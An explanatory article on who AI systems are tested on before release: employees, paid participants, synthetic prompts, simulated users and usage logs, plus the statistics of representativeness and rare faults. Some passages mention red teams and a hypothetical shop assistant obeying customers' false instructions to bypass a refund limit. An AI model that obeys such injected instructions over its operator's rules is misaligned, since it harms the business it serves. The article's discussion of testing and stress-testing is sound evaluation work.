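# Simulated and real users in pre-deployment AI evaluation: when a test set represents the people who will use the system

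## Who a system is tested on before release

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence system before releasing it to the public. The intended users do not have the system yet, so developers test it with a substitute, called the test population. This may consist of employees, paid participants, lists of written questions, programs that imitate customers, or conversations from an earlier product. The choice matters because an assistant may do well with an employee who knows how it works but badly with a customer who does not.

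### A shop's assistant, from first trial to release

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant on its website to deal with orders, returns and accounts. The assistant is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write a plausible continuation of the text it receives. The text it receives is called the prompt, and here it contains the shop's standing instructions, such as a limit on refunds, followed by the customer's message. Each message from the customer or the assistant is one turn of the conversation. A customer may need only one turn to ask about delivery to Norway but a dozen to resolve a missing parcel.

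A language model can't look up a customer's order on its own. *Evaluation best practices*, OpenAI's guide for companies that build products on its models, describes a very similar shop and adds three tools, which are software that the model can run. One looks up orders, one resets passwords and one answers common questions about products. A model that chooses which tools to use during a conversation is an agent. When a customer asks about an order without giving its number, the agent can ask for the number, run the lookup and then reply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with parts such as an interface or a content filter. Customers deal with the system, so the shop has to test all of it, because even a good model will give out wrong delivery dates if the order lookup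 is faulty.

The people who build the assistant test it first, typing in questions, reading the replies and changing the instructions. Colleagues from the rest of the company try it next. Intercom's *Test Fin AI Agent before rolling it out to customers*, a help page for companies that buy Intercom's support agent, recommends that staff try a set of control questions and note whether the agent gave the best response to each. At this stage, an employee plays the customer in every conversation and doesn't actually have the problem they describe.

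Retyping the same questions after every change soon becomes tedious, so the shop writes them down, adds what a good answer should contain, and has a program send the whole list to each new version. A fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring method is called a benchmark. Many benchmarks are public and are used to compare models from different companies; the shop's private list works the same way but covers its own returns policy. A grader is a person or a model that follows fixed instructions to label each reply as acceptable or faulty, though ordinary code can do the checking when the matter is simple enough. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked". An evaluation of that agent should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

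A written list doesn't include replies to questions the assistant asks. To test longer conversations, the shop can pay people to act as customers or have a second language model write the customer's messages. It may also have years of correspondence between customers and its human support staff. If it has run an earlier assistant, it may have a usage log, which records what users typed and what the system did in response. Langfuse's *Customer support chatbot* sketches a rollout for an imaginary software company in which the developers start by giving the agent questions that customers once sent in and comparing its drafts with the replies that support staff wrote at the time.

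In the middle stage of the same plan, the agent drafts an answer to every new request, and a member of staff edits the draft before sending it. The requests now come from people with problems of their own, but these people become real users of the agent only once it answers them directly. A real user is someone who uses the agent for their own purpose, not because a tester asked them to.

Companies often take that last step gradually. In an A/B test, the shop randomly assigns customers to the old or new version and compares results, such as how many problems each version resolves. In a staged release, it opens the assistant to a small group and adds more customers as long as things go well. Amazon launched its shopping assistant Rufus this way in 2024, starting with a small subset of customers in its mobile app and planning to add more US customers over the following weeks. At this stage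 the system is being tested on its intended users, so any fault that earlier tests missed reaches them.

### Five kinds of test population

Employees are usually the first test users because they are the easiest to get. They are already on the payroll, can start the same day, and are bound by contract to keep an unannounced product secret. They also know what the product should do and can describe faults in terms developers can act on. Anthropic first developed its programming agent Claude Code through quick rounds of feedback from employees and outside users, and added automated tests later. Xu, Flores and Jain (2026) write in *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* that the delivery company DoorDash also relied mostly on employee feedback and manual testing in its early evaluation of Ask DoorDash, an assistant for choosing restaurants and groceries.

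OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed new versions of ChatGPT at the time. Experienced model designers spent long periods talking with each candidate, in what were nicknamed "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. For its most capable models and riskier products, OpenAI also used red teams, groups inside and outside the company who try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system and do not try to act like typical customers. The company planned to add an "alpha" phase, in which a self-selected group of real users would comment before a launch.

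A role-playing participant is someone the tester recruits, usually for pay, to pursue a goal the tester has written. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited adults aged 18 to 80 through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, to talk to an airline's or a shop's customer-service agent. In one task, the participant had to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle while following written rules for playing the part. Participants then filled in a survey about whether the agent had completed the task and how the conversation had gone.

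This method lets a developer see outsiders use the system without launching it publicly or risking anyone's actual booking. Several people can also attempt the same task. Zhou and colleagues gave every task to three separate groups, which no company could do with its customers because each has a different problem. The survey also provides feedback that is hard to get from customers, who, as Langfuse notes, rarely rate a support chat. However, participants cost money each time, and somebody has to write their instructions, recruit them and check their work.

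Written prompts need no people while the test is running. Developers and subject experts write some, buy others, and can generate more in bulk with a language model; the generated prompts are called synthetic. The main advantage of written prompts is repeatability. Developers can put the same thousand questions to the old and new versions of a system, so a difference in score can't come from a different set of customers, although a model's answers do vary somewhat from run to run. Starting also takes little work. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks, based on failures that have already happened, enough for a young product. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the United States standards agency, says automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every objective of an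 evaluation.

A developer who uses written prompts also controls how hard the test is. A stress test uses cases chosen to be difficult, severe or adversarial rather than typical. The shop will want to know how its assistant handles a customer who reports a fortieth lost parcel, or who types in false instructions to get round the refund limit, and it could take months for such a customer to turn up. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that pre-release tests across the industry generally mix synthetic prompts, hand-written prompts and real prompts that testers picked for their difficulty, severity or hostile intent. This mix is suited to finding rare and serious faults, but its failure rate does not directly predict how often the system will fail with ordinary customers.

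A simulated user is a program, now usually a language model, that writes the user's side of a conversation. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, it can answer the assistant's questions. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated users to test customer-service agents. In each task, the simulated customer receives a written goal, and the agent receives tools and company rules. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state a correct agent would have left it in.

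DoorDash now tests changes to its customer complaints chatbot on simulated customers built from past cases. *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) explains that for a long time the company tried out changes on a small share of its users, often 1%, and staff read the transcripts to decide whether a change was safe. In one simulation, the model playing the customer received a description of a polite, detail-oriented and frustrated person whose order had arrived without three cookies and the pulled pork, and who could not reach the store. The simulated customer reported the missing food, asked how a credit differed from a refund, and chose a $55 refund. Substitute software replaced DoorDash's live systems, so no money moved. A model then graded the chatbot on eight points, including whether it had followed company policy and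 whether it had repeated itself.

Simulated users appeal to developers mainly because they make testing faster and safer. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* that, before simulation, DoorDash's developers could either try a change on customers, at the risk of serving them worse, or test it by hand, which was slow and might miss problems. Simulation also let them test cases of fraud, very large refunds and extreme delays, which their older test software could not handle. A full test of Ask DoorDash runs 50 scenarios eight times each. Xu and colleagues estimate that a developer who spent a minute on each of those 400 conversations would need more than six hours, whereas the simulator produces them in about 20 minutes. The simulated shopper who opens with "Reorder my usuals" has the same order history in every run,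 so a change in the score is more likely to come from the agent than from a change in what the stores have in stock. Changes to DoorDash's support chatbot that pass in simulation still go through an A/B test and monitoring after release.

Recorded conversations contain what real users wrote when they wanted something. The simplest way to use them is to extract the questions. Sher's *Batch test Fin AI Agent* describes a feature that lets Intercom's clients put real customer questions to the agent and check the answers before any customer sees them. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, samples merchants' conversations with its assistant Sidekick and has at least three product experts label each one. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* presents this as a replacement for hand-picked test sets, whose designers had to anticipate what merchants might ask.

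A whole conversation is harder to reuse because the customer's later messages respond to the old assistant's replies, and the new assistant may reply differently. Xu and colleagues rule out replaying past sessions against a modified version of DoorDash's shopping agent, which is one of their reasons for simulating shoppers. One way around the problem is to cut the recording off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write only the next reply. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation.

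Privacy restricts who can work with such records, since support logs contain many names, addresses and complaints. OpenAI removes identifying details first and uses only data from users who allow the company to improve its models with it. Outside researchers have much less access to such conversations. A shop launching its first assistant has no record of customers talking to one, even if it has kept many of their emails to its human staff.

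### From a test score to future customers

If the shop's assistant handles 90 out of 100 test conversations acceptably, that score alone does not show that nine in ten customers will get acceptable help. The test may include too many easy questions about opening hours and too few disputed refunds. Even test users with the right problems may explain them more clearly, or be more patient, than customers who have lost money. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they do not match real patterns of use, and OpenAI lists test sets that fail to reproduce live traffic among the common mistakes. Whatever population a system is tested on, the developer has to judge what the score shows about the people who will use it.

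Part of the answer depends on what the shop wants the score for. If it is choosing between two versions of the assistant, the better one has to score higher, but it does not matter much if both scores are too high. The score itself has to be accurate if the shop wants to estimate how many of its next ten thousand customers will get a wrong answer about a refund.

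## What it means for a test set to be representative

Statisticians have never agreed on one meaning for "representative". William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed the literature in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the textbook chapter *Statistics and language* reports that they found nine definitions, all in common use. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, traces a long argument over two ideas of a good sample. The first is a miniature of the population, with groups such as rich and poor or young and old in the right proportions. The second is whatever a random draw produces, because the researcher's preferences cannot affect who is chosen. Jerzy Neyman won most statisticians over to random sampling in 1934. Zhao prefers the miniature for the social sciences, where researchers can seldom draw at random and need some way to judge the imperfect samples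 they have. Developers of an unreleased system have an even harder problem, because the conversations they would like to sample have not happened yet.

A test set is representative of a population over a given period, for a given quantity, if measuring that quantity on the test set gives the same result as measuring it on everything the population does with the system in that period. The two results may still differ by chance, but by an amount that shrinks as the test set grows.

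The shop's test set might represent its present customers well but the customers it hopes to win in Norway badly. A random sample of November's conversations represents November, when people ask about delivery dates, but perhaps not January, when they return presents. Whether the test set is representative also depends on what the shop wants to estimate, including whether it is counting conversations or customers. If the shop samples conversations at random, someone who writes in ten times is ten times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who writes once. This sample works for estimating the share of conversations that go wrong, but it would distort an estimate of the share of customers who have ever had a bad answer.

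Data can still be useful when the level it estimates is wrong. Critics had shown that two very large surveys overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to them, argued that their measure of data quality could not determine whether a survey was suitable for tracking trends. Similarly, the shop can use a test that overstates performance if it is only choosing between two versions and the test overstates both equally.

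### Coverage, difficulty, realism and size

A test set has good coverage if it includes every kind of request that users make. It is representative if each kind appears about as often as it does in use, or is weighted to make up the difference. BIG-bench, a public benchmark of 204 tasks, has broad coverage, but *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that it concentrates on unusual tasks by design, so its average score does not describe performance in typical use. A random sample of conversations is representative but can miss rare requests. If one customer in a thousand attempts fraud, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a nine-in-ten chance of containing no fraud.

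Practical advice tends to conflate covering every type of request with matching how often each type occurs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) says that a test set should mirror the inputs a system will meet in production. It also recommends stratification, which means dividing requests into types and sampling from each so that rare types are not lost. But a test set with 50 cases of every type no longer reflects the true proportions, so the results have to be weighted to restore them.

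A test set of real users' messages can still be unrepresentative if the messages were chosen for their difficulty. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their transcripts. OpenAI points out that several benchmarks consist of small sets of difficult prompts picked from WildChat, while its own researchers used a representative sample of the collection. Only the sample could show how often a model goes wrong with WildChat's users, though the benchmarks are better for testing how it handles difficult requests.

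Realistic messages can also come from the wrong mix of people. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between language models and visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 of them and found that 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8% of the conversations but 19.4% of internet users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared in one conversation each. Whether this mismatch is a defect depends on the stated population. It is a serious defect if the product is meant for the whole world, but could be acceptable for a shop that sells only in Ohio.

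The standard example of a large but unrepresentative sample is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The American magazine asked more than 10 million people about the presidential election, received 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alfred Landon would win with 57% of the vote. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%. Bit by Bit's *Representation*, part of an online textbook on social research, attributes the error to the magazine's address lists, which came mainly from telephone directories and car registries and so over-represented the wealthy. Zhao mentions a rival explanation, that the people who replied differed from those who did not. Usage logs can have both problems, because they omit people who never tried the earlier product and may omit people who refused to share their data.

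Benchmark makers seldom sample carefully. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 27.0% of the benchmarks it reviewed used convenience sampling, taking whatever material was at hand, and only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. It gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that scores well may do worse with harder numbers. A smaller, better-sampled test set can be more informative and cheaper to run.

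### Composition and behaviour

A test can mislead because it contains the wrong mix of users or because the users in it act differently from real ones. We can separate these two causes by dividing users into non-overlapping groups, such as experienced users and newcomers. For each group, let p be its share of the intended users and q its share of the test. Let r^P be the system's failure rate with that group in actual use, and r^Q its failure rate with that group in the test. The true failure rate is then Σ p r^P and the test's failure rate is Σ q r^Q, where Σ is the sum over all groups.

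Now take an in-between quantity, Σ q r^P. This is the failure rate the test would have found if it had kept its own mix of groups but everyone in it had behaved as real users do. Subtracting it from the true rate leaves Σ (p − q) r^P, and subtracting the test rate from it leaves Σ q (r^P − r^Q). Together these make up the whole error:

true rate − test rate = Σ (p − q) r^P + Σ q (r^P − r^Q)

The first sum, the composition difference, is zero when every group has the same share in the test as in use. It is also zero when the system fails equally often with every group, because the mix then makes no difference. The second sum, the behaviour difference, is zero when the system fails with each group as often in the test as in use.

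Suppose the shop tests its assistant mostly on people who know it well.

| | Experienced users | Newcomers | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test (q) | 80% | 20% | |
| Failure rate in the test (r^Q) | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Share in use (p) | 30% | 70% | |
| Failure rate in use (r^P) | 2% | 16% | 11.8% |

The shop would expect 360 failures in its first 10,000 conversations and get 1,180. Composition accounts for 7.0 of the 8.2 percentage points between the two failure rates, since (0.3 − 0.8) × 2% subtracts one point and (0.7 − 0.2) × 16% adds eight. Behaviour accounts for the other 1.2, which is 0.2 × (16% − 10%). Real newcomers might fail more often than test newcomers because, for example, they don't know their order number or give up halfway through a reply.

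The obvious fix is to recalculate the test result with the true shares. That gives 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%, which is still well short of 11.8%. Reweighting recovers only 4.0 of the 7.0 points attributed to composition, because the shop has to use the 10% it measured for newcomers and does not know that the real figure is 16%. The other 3.0 points arise because the test has too few newcomers and the ones it has are also too easy to serve. This overlap is counted as composition in the formula, but it could just as legitimately be counted as behaviour. Behaviour therefore matters more than the figure of 1.2 points suggests. Once the shares are right, it accounts for the entire remaining error of 4.2 points.

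The split also depends on how the tester draws the groups. If the newcomers in the test are mostly in their twenties and the real ones mostly in their sixties, the difference counts as behaviour until someone divides newcomers by age. The second sum also includes anything else that varies within a group, such as a test database that is tidier than the real one. The two sums can have opposite signs and cancel. A test with too many newcomers who are unusually patient might give the right failure rate by luck, but the rate would be wrong as soon as either error changed.

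When records of real use exist, a developer can measure the mismatch in composition directly. *Trace2Eval* (2026) compared 14,603 records of people working with coding agents with 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which a model must repair existing software. Software developers made up 68.0% of the user profiles in the records and 81.5% of those in the benchmarks. The paper summarized such gaps with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. For the shop, it is half of 50 plus 50 points, or 50%. The composition difference cannot exceed the total variation multiplied by the distance between the highest and lowest group failure rates, which for the shop is 0.5 × 14 = 7.0 points. If the system fails at about the same rate for every group, the composition difference is therefore small even when the test set's mix of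 users is far from the real one.

The mix of users in a test set can matter even when the goal is only to choose the better of two versions. Suppose version A fails with 1% of experienced users and 20% of newcomers, and version B with 5% and 8%. If 20% of the test users are newcomers, A looks better, failing 4.8% of the time to B's 5.6%. If 70% of the real users are newcomers, A fails 14.3% of the time and B only 7.1%. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found a similar effect with existing models. It used a different mix of test questions for each of five applications, including an English legal chatbot and a Korean museum guide. For every application, the five best models were not the same five as on a general mix.

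### Importance weighting and its price

Recalculating by group is a simple form of importance weighting. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed what to do when the inputs used to fit a statistical model are distributed differently from those it is later applied to, but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The remedy is to weight each case by how common it is in the target population divided by how common it is in the sample. For the shop's groups, this weight is p/q, or 0.375 for an experienced user and 3.5 for a newcomer.

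The method can be used without clearly defined groups. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) trains two neural networks to estimate how probable a prompt is in an existing coding benchmark and in a new one. It then uses the ratio of the two probabilities to predict a language model's score on the new benchmark from its answers to the existing one.

Importance weighting rests on two assumptions, both of which *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds into its method for estimating scores in deployment. First, every user profile that occurs in use must be possible in the test. If q is zero for some group, p/q is undefined, so weighting cannot estimate how Norwegian customers fare if the test has none. Second, outcomes within each profile must follow the same pattern in the test as in use, which assumes no behaviour difference. The shop's newcomers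 break this second assumption, which is why weighting stops at 7.6%. Going further requires evidence from real people, such as human results used to correct simulated ones.

Weighting also reduces precision, because the result depends heavily on a few cases. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a measure of this loss, the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Healthcare Economist, a blog, explains it as roughly the size of an equal-probability sample that would be just as precise. If the shop's test had 1,000 cases, 800 would carry a weight of 0.375 and 200 a weight of 3.5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 2,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 2,562.5, or about 390. The margin of error is about 1.6 times as wide as it would have been if the shop had tested 300 experienced users and 700 newcomers.

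The figure of 390 covers only chance error. It does not mean that the weighted result is as good as one from a random sample of 390 real customers, because results from such a sample would centre on 11.8%. Still, CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, documentation for the statistical software R, says uneven weights can serve a survey's goals better than equal weights, for example where some subgroups respond much less than others. A shop that wants a reliable separate figure for blind customers, who may be one in a hundred, has to make them a much larger share of the test set and then weight them down in the overall score.

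### When a million conversations mislead

A company with an enormous log may feel that it can skip all this. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly what such a log is worth. Let N be the size of the population and n the number of members who end up in the data. Then:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how much it varies across the population. The important term is ρ, the correlation between a member's outcome and whether that member got into the data. If conversations that go wrong are as likely to be logged as those that go right, ρ and the error are both zero.

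The identity holds however the data were collected. Each member of the population has an outcome G and a number R, which is 1 if the data include them and 0 if not. The sample average of G is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is n/N. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by n/N. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives the formula.

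Suppose the shop's assistant will hold a million conversations in its first year, and 11.8% of them will go wrong. Volunteers who sign up early will hold 100,000 of the million. They are a little more skilful than everyone else, so they account for 5.9% of the conversations that go wrong and 10.5% of those that go right. That makes ρ about −0.05, which most people would call negligible. With σ at 0.32 and the square root at 3, the error is −4.8 points, so the volunteers' failure rate is 7.0%. The usual formula for a confidence interval, which assumes a random sample, would put the true rate between 6.8% and 7.1%. A random sample of about 44 conversations would, on average, have been as accurate.

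Using a large survey from the 2016 American election, Meng estimated a correlation (ρ) of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had stated their preference under those conditions, the result would have been as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Random sampling avoids this problem because it keeps ρ close to zero, and closer still as the population grows. When people select themselves, ρ does not shrink in this way, and for a given ρ, a larger population means a larger error relative to a random sample of the same size. Collecting more data the same way narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the bias.

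A developer can't calculate ρ from the log alone, because the log contains only people who were recorded and no one to compare them with. Pollsters can calculate it after an election by using the official count. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) estimated ρ for a worldwide COVID-19 survey from outside benchmark figures, so any errors in those figures carry over into the estimate. A developer usually has to wait for the release to estimate ρ, although the error in an earlier test can suggest a plausible range for the error in the next one.

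The identity also assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. *Big data, big problems* objects that it leaves out every survey error except sampling bias, and Meng likewise treats false answers as a separate and harder problem. In AI tests, ρ therefore measures only the effect of who and what got into the data. If people also behave differently because they know they are testing, that adds an error that ρ doesn't measure.

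### Rare faults and deliberately hard tests

Even a perfectly representative test may miss a rare fault. If a fault affects a share f of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent, randomly chosen conversations is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 cases give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of conversations. A test of 1,000 cases has a 63% chance of showing a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand, and a chance below 10% if the fault affects one in ten thousand.

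Statisticians use the same formula in reverse as the rule of three: if n cases show no failure, the true failure rate f is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives n × f ≈ 3 when f is small. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the shop can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% will go wrong, but that could still mean nearly 300 failures in 100,000 conversations.

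In both uses, f is the fault's rate among the people and requests in the test, which may differ from its rate after deployment. If a fault affects 0.5% of newcomers and nobody else, the shop's test of 1,000 cases, which includes 200 newcomers, has a 63% chance of showing it. A test with 700 newcomers, matching their true share, would have a 97% chance. If the fault appears only with a wording that no test user types, f is zero in the test and a larger n won't help. Kaur therefore treats sample size and representativeness as separate requirements. The cases must also be roughly independent, so fifty rewordings of the same complaint do not count as fifty cases.

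Stress tests exist largely because a random sample can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose one customer in 10,000 types false instructions to get round the refund limit, and the assistant obeys half of them. The fault then affects one conversation in 20,000, and the shop would need about 60,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the shop writes five such messages itself, it has a 97% chance of seeing the fault.

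When a good attack fails, that can also be evidence that the model is safe. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team's method would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten, so a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. To get equally strong evidence that a fault occurs in one ordinary prompt in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000, a tester would need to run about 4,400 prompts without seeing the fault. A failed attempt provides no evidence if the attack works equally well on safe and unsafe models, so a high success rate alone is little evidence that a stress test is good.

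*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that the choice between typical and adversarial cases depends on the purpose of the test. A stress test can show that a fault exists and check whether a repair has worked on known cases. If its requests resemble what real users send, it can also estimate how often the system fails on a particular kind of difficult request. It can't show how common such requests are. The shop's five messages might show that the assistant obeys about half the time, but the figure of one customer in 10,000 has to come from another source. The failure rate in use is the product of the two.

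A model's failure rate can be much higher on deliberately difficult prompts than in representative use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, reports that the version called Sol produced disallowed sexual content 5.2% of the time on a set of such prompts. It also gives a forecast, based on roughly representative past conversations, of 0.07% of all the model's turns. The first rate is about 74 times the second. For harassment, the corresponding figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) were 17.8% and 0.056%, a ratio of more than 300. Because the ratio varies this much, dividing a stress-test score by a fixed number cannot give the failure rate in use.

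In the two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, failure rates for sexual content changed in opposite directions from GPT-5.5. The rate on difficult prompts fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%, while the forecast rate for ordinary use rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. The fall may be due to chance, so the results do not clearly contradict each other. But the stress test on difficult prompts would not, by itself, have revealed the rise.

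Using hard cases that an earlier model got wrong also weakens comparisons between models, since a new model can score better simply because its weaknesses lie elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of attacks that other models had devised to defeat past GPT models. Astra refused more of them than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the card says the older models' lower scores were to be expected for that reason. Astra might also have learned to resist familiar attacks, so OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training to reduce this problem.

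## Employees, experts and paid participants as test users

People who test a system before release differ from its intended users mainly in what they know, what they want and the circumstances in which they use it. When a shop tests an AI assistant for its customers, for example, an employee knows what the assistant can do but not what was in a customer's parcel. The employee wants to find faults and a paid participant wants to finish the task and collect the fee, whereas the customer wants a refund. The testers may also be at a desk in a quiet office, while the customer is on a phone at a bus stop.

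A developer can partly correct for testers' knowledge by recruiting more newcomers, which reduces the composition difference. Recruiting does much less to correct for their motives and circumstances. A newcomer whom the shop pays to pretend to return a dress loses nothing if the assistant gets the refund wrong. Her extra patience is part of the behaviour difference, and it would remain even if the testers had the same mix of ages, languages and experience as real users.

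### Google Buzz

Google launched Buzz, a social network inside its email service Gmail, on February 9, 2010. Buzz automatically connected new users to the people they emailed and chatted with most. The list of these contacts was public by default, so anyone who opened a user's profile could see it, according to the Irish Times' *Privacy fears ruin the Buzz about new Gmail service*. Boulton (2010) reported in *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says* that several users noticed the problem within 24 hours. MIT Technology Review reported that a woman who blogged anonymously about surviving rape and abuse by her husband found that Buzz had made her ex-husband and his friends her followers.

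Google had tried Buzz on about 20,000 of its own employees and found no such problem. The product manager, Todd Jackson, admitted that the company had not offered Buzz to its Trusted Testers, a network of employees' friends and relatives (Kobie, *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt*).

At least two traits the employees shared could have hidden the fault. They were skilled users, and the digital rights group EFF pointed out that such people go through the available settings carefully, so a poorly chosen default does them little harm. They probably also had unusual lists of contacts. The consultant Roger Clarke objected to Buzz because people have several identities, each with its own network of contacts. An employee who tried Buzz at work would mostly have been connected to colleagues, which revealed nothing secret, whereas a member of the public might write most often to a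 divorce lawyer. Lauren Weinstein, an outside commentator, speculated that Google's open internal culture also made the exposure seem normal.

If these explanations are right, testing Buzz on more employees would not have helped. Suppose 1% of Gmail users had a frequent contact they needed to hide. A random sample of 300 users would very probably have included at least one such person, whereas a group of 20,000 colleagues who wrote mainly to each other might have included hardly any.

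Princeton CITP's *Google Buzzkill* (2010) argued that a more diverse group of testers would have been more likely to raise the issue, and GigaLaw's *Feedback May Prompt More Google Buzz Changes* (2010) reports that Jackson conceded that testing on employees had not been enough. But the choice of testers may not be the whole explanation. CNET's *What Google needs to learn from Buzz backlash* (2010) cites an unnamed source who said outsiders had tried Buzz in Google's usability lab. Perhaps nobody there mentioned privacy, or Google did not ask, or its engineers dismissed the concern. Dana Chisnell, who studies how people use software, told MIT Technology Review that such research mostly checks mechanical tasks, such as whether people can work out how to add friends. An outsider could have completed such a task without learning who could see the list.

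Google soon replaced automatic following with suggestions that users could decline. Joseph Bonneau, a privacy researcher at the University of Cambridge, noted that the change could not undo what Buzz had already exposed. EPIC's *In re Google Buzz* records that the privacy group's complaint led to a 2011 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

### Beta testers and ordinary users

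Many companies also give a nearly finished product, called a beta version, to volunteers outside the company. These volunteers have their own computers and contacts, but unlike most people, they chose to try unfinished software. Mozilla's *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?* (2010) reports a survey of more than 30,000 people, about 7% of those trying a new version of the Firefox browser. Among respondents, 96% were men, more than three quarters were under 35, and 71% rated their technical skill as advanced. Mozilla concluded that the sample was far from representative of Firefox users, though part of the imbalance may come from who answers surveys.

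A larger study found that beta testers were broadly similar to standard users. Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues (2018), in *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users*, compared 77,028 devices running a beta version of ESET's security software with 499,142 running the standard version. They excluded installations inside the company, so the results describe volunteers, not employees. The two groups had very similar hardware. Beta testers were a little younger, 33 on average against nearly 36, and rated their computer skills slightly higher. The researchers sorted people into 42 types by age, sex and education, and the beta group lacked only two of them, women aged 71 to 80 with a primary education and women of that age with a college education.

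The shares by country differed far more. Iran had 16.2% of the standard users but 3.0% of the beta testers, and the United States had 10.1% and 2.0%. Stavova and colleagues still judged the beta testers reasonably representative because they saw no segment of standard users that was largely under-represented, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for Iran. The beta had good coverage, since nearly every type of person and computer appeared in it somewhere, but a fault that affected only Iranian users would have looked about a fifth as common as it was.

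One of their measurements is relevant to EFF's explanation for Buzz. During installation, users could click a link to see where the program would be stored and change the location. Among beta testers, 2.6% did so, compared with 1.1% of standard users. People who try software early may be more likely to inspect a default setting, although the difference is too small to matter for most purposes.

A similar problem arises when a company releases a product in stages, because early adopters are seldom typical users. LinkedIn replaced its mobile app in November 2015 and wanted to know whether users were more likely to recommend the new app than the old one. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) explains that the company could survey any active user about the old app, but only people who had installed the new app could be asked about it. Those who had not installed it used LinkedIn differently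 and rated it differently from those who had, so the company had to correct for the difference.

Short trials also include too many frequent users. A one-week trial will include someone who visits the shop's website every day but will probably miss someone who visits once a month. In *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically that frequent users can account for much of the gap between a short trial's result and what happens after release, and proposed a correction that resamples the trial data.

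Mozilla later looked for a more typical group among its beta users. *Finding Firefox Beta Subsets Resembling Release* (2021) describes a project that used statistical matching to forecast how a version of Firefox would behave after its general release. For each ordinary user, an analyst looks for a beta user with similar recorded characteristics, which might include the type of computer and the hours of use, and sets aside the remaining beta users. The method suits forecasts of browser speed, which depends heavily on the computer, but it can't correct for anything the company hasn't recorded. Matching treats two people with the same laptop and the same hours of browsing as equivalent, even if one enjoys reporting faults and the other only wants to read the news.

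### Why companies still test on their employees

Internal trials are still useful. They are cheap and discreet, and employees can try a product when it barely works. CNET notes that technology companies commonly use their own products, a practice known as dogfooding, partly to find flaws before the public does. Weinstein thought internal use was excellent for catching technical defects, even though it had not revealed the privacy problem in Buzz.

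Employees may also search harder for faults. *What is wrong with you?* (2022) collected conversations with a chatbot from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams. Some were with the public and others were with internal workers whose job was to probe the chatbot, and the paper describes the workers as much more proactive. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021), paid users' conversations with a spoken chatbot averaged 14.5 turns, compared with 11.7 for real users, though the paid group held only 87 conversations. A tester who keeps probing has more chances to find a fault than a customer who gives up early, so the share of faulty conversations in such a trial doesn't predict the share after release.

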